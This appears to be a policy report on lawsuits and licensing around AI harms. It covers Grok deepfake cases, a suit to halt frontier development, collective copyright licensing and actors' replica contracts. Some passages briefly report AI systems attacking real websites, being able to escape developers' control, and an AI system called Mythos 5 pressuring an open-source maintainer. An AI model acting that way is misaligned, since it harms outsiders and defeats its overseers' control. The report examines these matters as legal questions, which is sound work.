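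The companies' evidence was weak. They had repeated the foundation's prompts in the version of Grok built into X, which refused them, but their safeguards apparently did not cover the separate Grok app. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such prompts are forbidden. They also argued that no one can technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance, which contradicted their claim that abuse was impossible. Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, and it could do so with an account and a photograph, without the kind of internal documents that the authors had to get from Anthropic.

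The companies also argued that the user makes the picture and Grok is merely a tool. The judge replied that a court can order a company to prevent harm without first deciding whether the company is liable for it. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to stop the harm. This gives non-users a much faster route, because a claim for damages may involve years of argument over how to divide blame between the developer and an anonymous user, while an injunction only requires the judge to identify who can fix the problem.

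### What the order costs and how far it reaches

The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing undressed images of people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the country. The X companies may not offer Grok on their platform while it breaks these rules, though only the first rule applies to the American X company. All three companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they comply. Each faces a penalty of €100,000 per day of violation, up to €10 million.

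At that rate xAI would reach the €10 million maximum in 100 days. A month of violations would cost it about €3 million, roughly the revenue from 100,000 subscriptions to Grok's $30 monthly plan. Letting users undress strangers in images is unlikely to bring in that many extra subscribers, so the penalty probably exceeds the cost of a better filter. But because of the cap, a company willing to pay €10 million could keep violating the order without further penalty unless Offlimits returned to court. Before the ruling, the case put almost no pressure on xAI. If it lost, it would only have to do what Offlimits had asked for in February and pay its share of €2,226.57.

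If the companies are right that no filter catches everything, they can be certain of complying with the order only by removing the feature, even for users who want harmless edits. The judge was unsympathetic, noting that the companies would owe nothing if they ensured the result they said they had already achieved.

The summary in Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), the Dutch original, limits the ban to images of people who live in the Netherlands and to making and spreading images there. xAI would not breach the order if a man in Ohio used Grok to undress a neighbour there in an image. Offlimits (2026) went further than the order when it announced that the ruling applies worldwide, reasoning that Grok does not check where victims live and so cannot lawfully offer the feature anywhere.

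But if he uses Grok to undress a photo of a woman who lives in Utrecht, xAI is in breach, because the ban depends on where she lives, not where he is. Blocking the feature for Dutch users would therefore not be enough. The Netherlands has about 18 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. If Grok's targets had been spread evenly over the world's population, about 6,600 of the 3 million images would have shown Dutch residents, or 600 a day, and one is enough to trigger that day's penalty. Unless xAI can tell where the person in a photo lives, the safe course is to switch off undressing everywhere. Offlimits is therefore wrong about the legal scope but has a good point about the practical effect, provided that xAI obeys.

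It is unclear whether xAI has obeyed the ruling. There seem to be no public reports of an appeal, collected penalties or the written explanation xAI owed the foundation. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes the ruling but mentions none of these. Collecting penalties from the American companies could be difficult, because American courts often refuse to enforce foreign penalties. EU rules make it easier to collect from the Irish company.

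### Doe v. xAI

On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next day she found that Grok had published an altered version, and on 23 January she sued xAI as Jane Doe in federal court in San José, California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, she wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok depicted in a sexualised image without consent. She seeks damages on many grounds, including negligence, defamation, public nuisance and the use of her likeness.

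Doe also claims that Grok is a defective product, so the wrong she alleges under this claim is xAI's development decisions. Her lawyers list five precautions they say are common in the industry.

| Precaution | How it works | What the complaint alleges about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The developer removes sexual and abusive pictures before training | xAI did not use standard methods |
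| Red teaming | Outside experts try to defeat the safeguards before release | xAI did not do it adequately |
| Filtering prompts | Software stops a harmful request before the model acts on it | xAI did not set it up properly on X |
| Standing instructions | The developer gives the model written rules with every request | They placed no general restriction on adult sexual content |
| Checking images | Software inspects a finished picture before the user sees it | The check was missing or ineffective |

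These are allegations, and xAI has disputed similar ones in Amsterdam. If a jury accepted them, the verdict would cover decisions about training data and testing that the Dutch judge never examined. The Amsterdam order requires xAI to achieve a result but doesn't specify how.

MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that the lawyers filed an amended complaint in May. The case now has four plaintiffs. Three use X and say that Grok altered their photographs in the first days of January. The fourth, South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to be a user. She claims that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child, and she learned of it only after his arrest in February. Grok's images of her never appeared on X.

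xAI tried to make the plaintiffs use their real names. On 30 July Judge P. Casey Pitts refused, and found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Losing on this point could have ended the case in practice, since a woman who sues over a fake nude under her own name invites people to look for it.

### Who agreed to be sued in Texas

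The larger dispute was over X's terms of service, which since November 2024 have directed users to bring any lawsuit in northern Texas, in a district that does not include X's headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called this "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" on an update notice twice and had kept using their accounts through June, which the terms treat as consent. Three judges in the same California district had already enforced the Texas clause.

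The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not produced screenshots of the sign-up screens or specified who had seen which. X had also revised its terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff opened his account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future versions.

None of this applies to Roe, because a choice-of-court clause ordinarily binds only people who agreed to the contract containing it. Roe may therefore have the strongest position on where to sue, despite having the weakest connection to the company. The three account holders are also non-users in this dispute, but xAI wanted to hold them to a contract they had accepted in order to post on a social network. If Pitts had sent only those three to Texas, the proposed class might have split between two courts.

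On 28 September Pitts declined to pause or transfer the case, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. In August, a San José judge hearing a privacy suit by a Grok user called Skaggs held that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen gave clear enough notice of the terms to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. Another judge did send a case against X to Texas, in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), but the plaintiff had not opposed the move.

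Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, fared worse. She sued in New York in January over nude images that she says Grok made of her, some based on childhood pictures. The judge denied her request for an emergency order but directed xAI to explain why he should not grant one, according to *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (Mealey's, 2026). In July a judge refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas. xAI had sued her there, claiming that she broke its terms by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying" in a filing noted in Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*.

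Doe's case has moved slowly. Berger Montague has become interim class counsel, and in October the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, reported that four firms would lead the litigation. There has been no report of a judge certifying the class. If a judge does certify it, the lawyers will have to find its members. X can presumably notify the account holders whose posts Grok answered, but someone like Roe may not know that a picture exists.

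### Children, a member of Parliament and a user

Lawyers filed a separate proposed class action on 16 March for three people whose real photographs Grok allegedly turned into child sexual abuse material. In Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation*, the lawyers allege that xAI also earned money by licensing Grok to other companies' apps, whose customers made such images on xAI's servers. If so, the licensing was a release decision that restricting the feature on X does not address. The lawyers later added plaintiffs and named a second developer, Stability AI, as a defendant.

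The children's claims could cost xAI more than Doe's. They rely partly on Masha's Law, a federal statute that entitles victims of certain child sexual abuse crimes to $150,000 without proof of the exact loss. If the court applied it to 1,000 people, xAI would owe $150 million, many times the maximum Dutch penalty. The plaintiffs would first have to show that xAI itself violated the criminal provisions behind the statute, which is much harder than showing that it could have installed a filter. They also seek an injunction. Legislators in Minnesota have acted more directly by banning nudification tools, and the ban remains in force during xAI's constitutional challenge, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

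Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that another proposed class action, filed in August, accuses xAI of training Grok on its own abusive outputs. If that is true, blocking new pictures would not remove what the model learned from those outputs, and the plaintiffs would need an order about training data or retraining.

In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a claim in the High Court that tests whether a developer is liable for sexualised images its users generate, according to *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July she asked for an order making xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. If the order is narrow, xAI could comply with a filter that recognises only Asato. An order to stop Grok undressing anyone would also protect millions of people who took no part in the case. The wording of any order therefore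 matters more to other impersonation targets than whether she wins damages.

xAI has taken the argument that users are to blame a step further. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes its July lawsuit against a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. Suing him may deter others, but it comes after the picture exists, and many users who do this are hard to identify.

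### What European law offers elsewhere

Offlimits relied on a Dutch article, but the Representative Actions Directive of 2020 requires every EU member state to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, seek injunctions and redress when a business breaks listed EU laws, including the GDPR. A body seeking an injunction does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the business was at fault. In redress cases, each country may include people automatically or require them to sign up, but people living in another member state must always sign up.

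The directive protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A private person shown in a fake picture made by a stranger can plausibly count as one, even though she has bought nothing. A novelist who objects to the use of her books in training probably cannot, because writing is her profession.

Article 80 of the GDPR avoids this difficulty by protecting data subjects, who need not be consumers. A data subject can authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. Member states may also let such a body act without anyone's authorisation, so that it can stop the processing even when non-users do not know that a company has their photograph. That second option does not cover compensation. A representative seeking money for non-users must therefore find them and get their authorisation first, or rely on another law.

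The revised Product Liability Directive is more useful for physically injured bystanders. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, whether or not they bought or used the product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or its role in the injury is likely, the court can presume that too.

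The directive would benefit a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. It might also benefit someone whose private files an AI agent destroyed, since it covers the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The target of an impersonation would have to show medically recognised psychological damage, because an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. The open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted would get nothing for the time he spent and the pressure on him. The directive provides only for compensation, so it influences safeguards through the expected cost of future claims.

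### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, which now includes xAI, in a state court in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models. The four are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the objectors in the Clearview case.

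The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices they call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves, building artificial general intelligence, and deploying systems that hack outsiders' computers or can escape their developers' control. The complaint also describes the companies' conduct as a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms the public at large. It cites as evidence incidents in which models attacked real websites and warnings by the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four.

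The non-profits in effect speak for everyone whom advanced AI might kill or harm, the broadest claim to represent non-users in any of these cases, but they are suing over a much smaller injury. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats. They claim this injury because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. In a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organisation spends countering an unlawful practice can qualify, so long as it is not a cost of the lawsuit itself.

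This solves the standing problem but somewhat weakens accountability. The Amsterdam judge had to consider whether Offlimits adequately represented the people it spoke for. The San Francisco court has to check the non-profits' own losses, but it need not consider whether the public wants a halt. A halt would also affect people who hope better models will lead to new medicines, and they have no say in the case.

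Standing is only the first obstacle. Lawyers were already sceptical in September that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, as the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* indicates. Offlimits could show a judge a video made three days before the hearing, whereas the non-profits can show past hacking incidents but must connect them to a much larger disaster that has not happened. An injunction must specify exactly what the defendant has to stop doing, and the developers disagree about what counts as general intelligence or self-improvement. A judge may well decide, as Hamilton did about face searching, that such a choice belongs to legislators. Even a complete victory would not bind developers elsewhere in the world.

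The lawsuit also gives the companies little reason to change course while it is pending. If they lose, they will have to stop, and stopping now would only make that happen sooner. Pressure to stop earlier would have to come from bad publicity, documents that emerge in discovery, or a court order before trial.

State attorneys general are better placed, since they can sue for the public without having lost anything themselves. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It did not attribute the pause to Florida, and the timing alone does not prove the lawsuit caused it. Eight other states are seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are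 aligned with human values.

A joint settlement would carry its own legal risk. Bot Mutiny notes a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If the companies settled with the non-profits by promising to pause together, the plaintiffs in that case would probably cite the promise against them.

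## Collective licensing of works used in training

Lawsuits over training usually start after a developer has copied the works. A licence can settle the terms beforehand, and a collective licence can do this for authors who could never negotiate with a developer alone. A collective management organisation licenses many rightsholders' works together and divides the fees among them. These organisations have collected fees from schools and companies for decades. Several now offer licences for AI training, but few developers seem to have signed up.

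### From mandate to payment

A rightsholder first gives the organisation a mandate, meaning permission to license certain uses of their work. In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) licenses text and images from books, journals and magazines. Its four owners are Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which represents more than 4,500 publishers; the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which represents about 130,000 writers; and two bodies for visual artists, DACS and PICSEL. Serena Dederding, the CLA's general counsel, described this structure to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

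The organisation then sets a tariff, which may be a flat fee, a price per work or a share of the licensee's revenue. The licence lists the permitted uses, which for AI can include training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up texts while answering a question. The licensee reports which works it has used, and the organisation may audit the licensee's records. The organisation deducts its costs from the fees and distributes the rest.

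Reporting which works were used is the difficult step with AI. Reema Selhi of DACS told the inquiry that a picture might reach a training set from a book cover, or from someone's photograph of a work in a gallery. DACS and PICSEL had not joined the CLA's AI licence because they could not tell which images it would cover. Some developers object that detailed records would be too expensive. Ed Newton-Rex, a former employee of the image-generator company Stability AI who now runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators, answered that developers already keep such records because they need them to train the next model. A licence could therefore give authors information that the writers who sued Anthropic had to get through discovery, but only about developers that sign it.

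If the organisation shares out the money by length, the payment for one work is

F × (1 − a) × w ÷ W

where F is the fee, a is the fraction the organisation keeps for its costs, w is the number of words in the work and W is the number in the whole collection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays £20 million a year to license 200,000 books of 80,000 words each and 4 million articles of 1,000 words each, or 20 billion words in all. If the licensing organisation keeps 10 per cent, £18 million remains, or 0.09 pence a word. A book earns £72 and an article 90p. If authors and publishers split the money equally, a novelist gets £36 a year for a book and a journalist 45p for an article.

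These sums are small even though the fee is large. Newton-Rex said HarperCollins has licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each. The developer would have to pay about £833 million a year for the pool to pay even £3,000 a book.

The sharing rule greatly affects what members receive. If every work counted equally, each would earn £4.29, and the books' share of the money would fall from 80 per cent to about 5 per cent. The developer pays the same either way, so the members have to agree on the rule among themselves. Selhi pointed out that members govern their organisations. By contrast, authors in the Anthropic class action could object to the terms of the settlement but could not vote on them.

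### Four kinds of scheme

The CLA's AI licence is voluntary, so it covers only rightsholders who opt in. Legislators can widen coverage in several ways. Under extended licensing, a deal that an organisation negotiates for its members also applies to other rightsholders of the same kind unless they opt out. Mandatory collective management takes away an author's power to make or refuse a deal alone, although the organisation can still turn a developer down. A statutory licence goes further, because the law gives developers permission and leaves authors only a right to payment.

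Any law that limits an author's rights in this way must pass the three-step test in the Berne Convention and later copyright treaties. Under this test, countries may make exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

| Model | Who is covered | Can an author refuse? | Three-step test |
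|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Rightsholders who sign up | Yes, by staying out | No obstacle, because authors consent |
| Extended | Members, and similar rightsholders who have not opted out | Yes, if they know about the scheme | Easier to pass while the opt-out works |
| Mandatory | Everyone in the category | Not alone, but the organisation can | Doubtful, because authors lose individual control |
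| Statutory | Everyone whose work the law covers | No | Doubtful, even with fair payment |

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* applies the three-step test to statutory schemes. On the first step, a World Trade Organization panel has required exceptions to be clearly defined and narrow, but almost any text can become training data. However, exceptions for private copying also affect huge numbers of works and have survived. The second step is easier to pass because one work's share of the revenue from a huge training set, such as the novelist's £36, is too small to count as an important part of the work's normal exploitation. On the third step, fair payment can make up for much of the prejudice to authors, but they still lose the ability to refuse uses they find objectionable.

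The article describes a dilemma. A scheme that covers only copying for training might pass the test, but it would leave developers liable when a model reproduces a text it has memorised. If the scheme also covered those outputs, it could compete with the authors' own sales and would probably fail. The dilemma seems real, but a training-only scheme still seems workable, since a developer might well pay to remove one legal risk and use filters to reduce the other.

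Extended collective licensing lets rightsholders opt out, but an opt-out is hard to apply to models that have already been trained. In November 2024, Spain's government published a draft decree on AI training that would have required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of an opt-out. The draft did not explain how developers could do this with a model they had already trained. Authors' organisations strongly opposed it, and the government withdrew it after two months, according to the second part of Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*.

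### The licences on offer

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) first promised its licence for the third quarter of 2025, in *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence*. In December 2025, Dederding still planned to launch it within the next year. On 10 March 2026, PLS invited publishers to opt in. Publishers choose which texts to put in an online store that the CLA has built, and AI companies would pay to use the store for training and for looking up answers. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that the CLA had begun only "early discussions with AI companies" at that point.

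STIM, a Swedish music organisation, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025. The Copyright Clearance Center offers a collective AI licence in the United States. STIM, the Center and the CLA do not seem to have named any leading AI developer as a licensee for training, and there seem to be no public totals for what developers have paid them. The CLA's description of its licence covers which texts a developer may use and for what purposes, but includes no conditions on a model's behaviour, safeguards or release.

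Developers pay for some works directly. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list kept by an American rightsholders' group, presents these deals as proof of a robust and expanding market. Kluwer Copyright Blog cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 agreements between March 2023 and February 2025, but notes that this route suits only well-funded companies. A photographer with no legal department is unlikely to get such a deal. DACS offered a copyright licence to almost every company that makes image generators, without evident success. It has about 200,000 high-quality images, some of them unavailable anywhere else, and no AI company wanted to pay for those.

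### When a licence is worth buying

A developer that already has the texts gains little from a licence except protection against lawsuits. In the formula for leverage, the fee is part of C, the cost of changing course. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could lose £200 million in court for training without permission. Paying £20 million for a licence makes sense only if it thinks the chance of losing is above 10 per cent. If a new ruling cuts that chance to 2 per cent, the developer will pay at most £4 million. The book that earned £72 then earns at most £14.40, and the organisation cannot prevent this by negotiating.

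The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard that many of the companies DACS had contacted wanted to wait for a British government consultation, in which ministers had favoured letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. Newton-Rex told the committee that he had seen the most demand for licences in music, where record labels readily sue, though he added that people at AI music companies also tend to care about music. He also knew of investors who refused to fund companies because those companies paid for data and their competitors didn't.

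PLS's chief executive, Tom West, expects developers to sign partly because publishers are blocking unlicensed scraping, which makes good texts harder to get. This scarcity would give PLS leverage even if unlicensed training were legal, but only over texts that developers do not already have. The lack of interest in DACS's exclusive pictures suggests that scarcity alone is not enough.

The legal risk varies by country. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026) reports that rightsholders have filed more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, most of which depend on fair use. The question is unsettled, as the rulings listed in *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026) show. Training was fair use in the Anthropic case but not in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which concerned a rival legal search tool, and OpenAI won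 a case in India.

### Opting out under European law

In the EU, developers can train on many works without a licence. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets them copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data for patterns, unless the rightsholder has opted out. A developer needs permission to use an opted-out work, so a collective body could in principle bargain over all the works its members have withheld.

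Opting out is difficult in practice. There is no standard format, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out. Website owners often use robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should not access, but many scrapers ignore it, and blocking scrapers can also remove a site from search results. Rightsholders also can't control every copy of their work. Newton-Rex, who composes choral music, has no say over when choirs broadcast their recordings of it. At an AI company where he worked, fewer than 10 per cent of the people offered an opt-out used it. He said the others missed the email or were not sure what it meant, so it is a mistake to treat them as willing.

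Article 4 also weakens extended licensing in individual countries. A national scheme cannot charge for works that EU law already lets developers use for free, so it can cover only works whose owners have opted out of Article 4's mining exception. An author who wants to refuse any use of their work in training would have to opt out of that exception first and then of the licence.

The exception may cover more than collective bodies had hoped. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, but added that the exception generally allows training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also found that this reading passes the three-step test, though he reserved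 the right to refine his views on hypothetical matters (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues instead that generative uses are incompatible with the test. The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. If a chatbot retrieves an article and reuses its wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, it may infringe the publisher's rights. Publishers would then have rights to license, but Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that no competition authority has found that they can bargain with Google.

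If the court agrees with Szpunar, collective bodies in Europe will have little to charge for when members have neither opted out nor restricted access. Viveca Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, questions whether Nordic organisations currently comply with EU law when they extend paid licences to uses that an exception permits.

### GEMA's cases in Munich

GEMA, a German music organisation with more than 100,000 members, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine songs, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*. A year later the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT. The court rejected OpenAI's defence under the text and data mining exception because a memorised text is a copy that stays in the model and no longer serves any analysis, as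 Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains.

The court issued an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. Euronews (2025) reported that the bill could run to hundreds of thousands of euros, which is small for OpenAI, so the injunction matters more. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court made the developer responsible for preventing further infringements, even though it is difficult to remove a text from a trained model. OpenAI could respond with filters, licences or retraining. A filter is surely the cheapest option for nine lyrics, so the ruling alone gives OpenAI little reason to change its training data.

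The reasoning could extend to many more songs, but GEMA would have to show that a model had memorised them. That is probably easier for a hit that appears on thousands of websites than for an obscure song. A collective body can partly make up for this by negotiating one licence that covers both kinds of song, so that the writers of obscure songs also earn something from the threat of lawsuits over the hits.

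According to MME (2026), OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. The appeal seems to be undecided, so the judgment is not final. GEMA wants fees for training as well as for outputs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. If the EU court adopts Szpunar's view of training, GEMA's claim to fees for outputs will be safer than its claim to fees for training.

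On 31 July 2026 GEMA won a second case in Munich, against the American AI music company Suno. The court barred Suno from closely imitating six songs without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that the court also held Suno liable for damages. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions, so it lacked the lawful access that the mining exception requires. The court also ruled on the copying Suno did for training in the United States, and spent 30 pages on American fair use before finding an infringement, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

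That part of the ruling could matter a great deal to collective bodies, because developers can otherwise choose where to train. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim against Stability AI because it could not prove that the training took place there. The Munich judges avoided that problem, but other European courts may not follow them.

### What the European Parliament asked for

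On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to promote voluntary collective licences for each creative sector and to make developers fully disclose their training data. Parliament also wanted the EU Intellectual Property Office to manage opt-outs and support licensing. It proposed that courts presume a developer had infringed copyright if it did not meet its disclosure duties, unless the developer proved otherwise.

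The presumption would probably give rightsholders the most leverage. A writer who suspects that a developer trained on her blog usually has no way to prove it, so the developer faces almost no risk. Under the presumption, a developer that kept its data secret would have to prove that it had not used her work. This would especially help small rightsholders, who cannot afford a long fight over evidence. But the resolution only requests the presumption, so the writer cannot rely on it in court.

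After a call for evidence, the European Commission opened a further consultation on 29 September, according to its *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*. The consultation closed on 3 November. Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that it is meant to prepare "targeted changes" to copyright law. No legislative proposal seems to have followed yet.

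The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make their works easier for AI companies to use. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licences cannot achieve both, because they leave out small creators and small developers. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, proposes that any company selling access to a model trained on public content should pay a percentage of its EU revenue into a single fund, wherever it trained the model. Collective bodies would distribute most of the money to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects would get the rest. Developers could then train on anything publicly available, and authors could opt out only by putting their work behind a paywall or another access control.

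Such a levy avoids the weakness of voluntary licensing, since a developer would owe the money even if training without a licence carried no legal risk. But the developer would owe the same percentage whether or not it trained on a particular novel, so the levy gives it no reason to respect the novelist's wishes. The French developer Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026, which suggests that some developers would rather pay a predictable charge than deal with millions of opt-outs. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also favours a levy, but proposes putting the money into a general fund for open information, with no right to payment for individual authors. It also proposes keeping opt-outs and listing them in an EU registry.

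### Who benefits

In a DACS survey of 1,000 artists, 84 per cent were willing to license their works for AI if they were paid. The creators DACS represents earn about £12,500 a year on average, so even modest payments would help. A collective licence is also one of the few arrangements that can protect authors before a developer trains a model.

But voluntary schemes miss people who never hear of them, and small creators are the least likely to have the time or knowledge to join. Extending the licence to everyone who has not opted out would solve this by covering those people without their knowledge. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm. With the invented figures above, a novelist who misses an opt-in scheme loses £36 a year. If she objects to AI training and misses the chance to opt out, a developer trains on her book against her will, perhaps irreversibly. For an author who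 objects, the opt-in scheme is clearly better, even if it leaves many willing authors unpaid.

A statutory licence would pay creators for the use of their work but would not let them refuse it. That may be a reasonable trade for a songwriter who mainly wants an income. A writer who does not want to help build a product that competes with her would lose the ability to refuse, which is all she wanted. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns more generally that Europe could end up with a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, without resolving either consent or how revenue is divided.

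Copyright licences also pay only people who own rights in a work. If a developer trains on a portrait, the photographer may receive a few pence, but the person in the picture receives nothing and has no vote in the photographer's organisation. Someone whose medical history appears in a news article is in the same position. Creative Commons considers copyright unsuitable for deepfakes and prefers personality rights, which protect a person's control over their own identity. To protect people from impersonation, a licence would have to cover the face or voice itself, regardless of who took the photograph or made the recording.

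## Collective bargaining over voices, faces and personal data

Screen actors already license their faces and voices collectively through their unions. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or appearance, which a studio can use to produce scenes the performer never acted. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, negotiates rules on replicas with the studios, and its members can strike if the studios reject its terms. AI was one of the main issues in its 118-day strike in 2023.

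SAG-AFTRA's current contract for film, television and streaming runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The union began talks with the AMPTP, the studios' association, on 9 February and reached a tentative deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) reports that members then voted on the deal, with 91.42 per cent of returned ballots in favour.

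### What an actor consents to

Under the contract, a studio generally needs a performer's consent to use a replica, but it need not ask again to digitally change a scene the performer has already acted if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". This wording could have allowed a studio to rewrite the script after filming and treat the new version as the scripted one. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that only a script the performer had received by the last day of acting the scene now counts.

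Two other clauses extend the need for consent. One gives replicas that studios can now build from ordinary footage the same protection as those made by scanning an actor. The other requires studios to get consent before using a replica to make an actor speak another language, but only in productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027.

A studio must have a business reason for requesting a scan, but doesn't automatically have to tell the performer what it is. An actor with two lines in a series may well agree without asking, for fear of losing the part. Collective bargaining helps because the studio owes the same minimum terms to whoever takes the part.

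The contract also bars studios from using fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the production, except for security, and from using a child's replica in nude or sexual scenes. Studios may give access to replicas only to people with a legitimate business need.

The duration of consent matters as much as its scope. A British deal announced in November 2026 limits a producer's permission to a specific project and rules out "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). An actor who agrees to a replica at 22 can therefore refuse the next project, or charge more for it if she has become famous.

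### What the studios pay

Performers sometimes bring a digital replica of themselves that they made or had made elsewhere. Studios already needed consent to use one, but the performer and studio could agree on any fee. The 2026 contract sets a minimum fee at the rate for a day's acting. It also adds residuals, the payments actors receive when a production is shown again, wherever a human performance would have earned them.

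Advertisers have a separate contract with the union, agreed in 2025. According to SAG-AFTRA, an advertiser that generates a performance with an actor's replica pays one and a half times the normal session fee, plus the usual fees for using the commercial. The advertiser therefore pays a higher session fee, though it may still save on travel and filming.

High fees for replicas could push studios towards synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any identifiable person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that he sees very little difference in what the two can do (*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The main difference is that a replica is based on someone who can refuse and must be paid.

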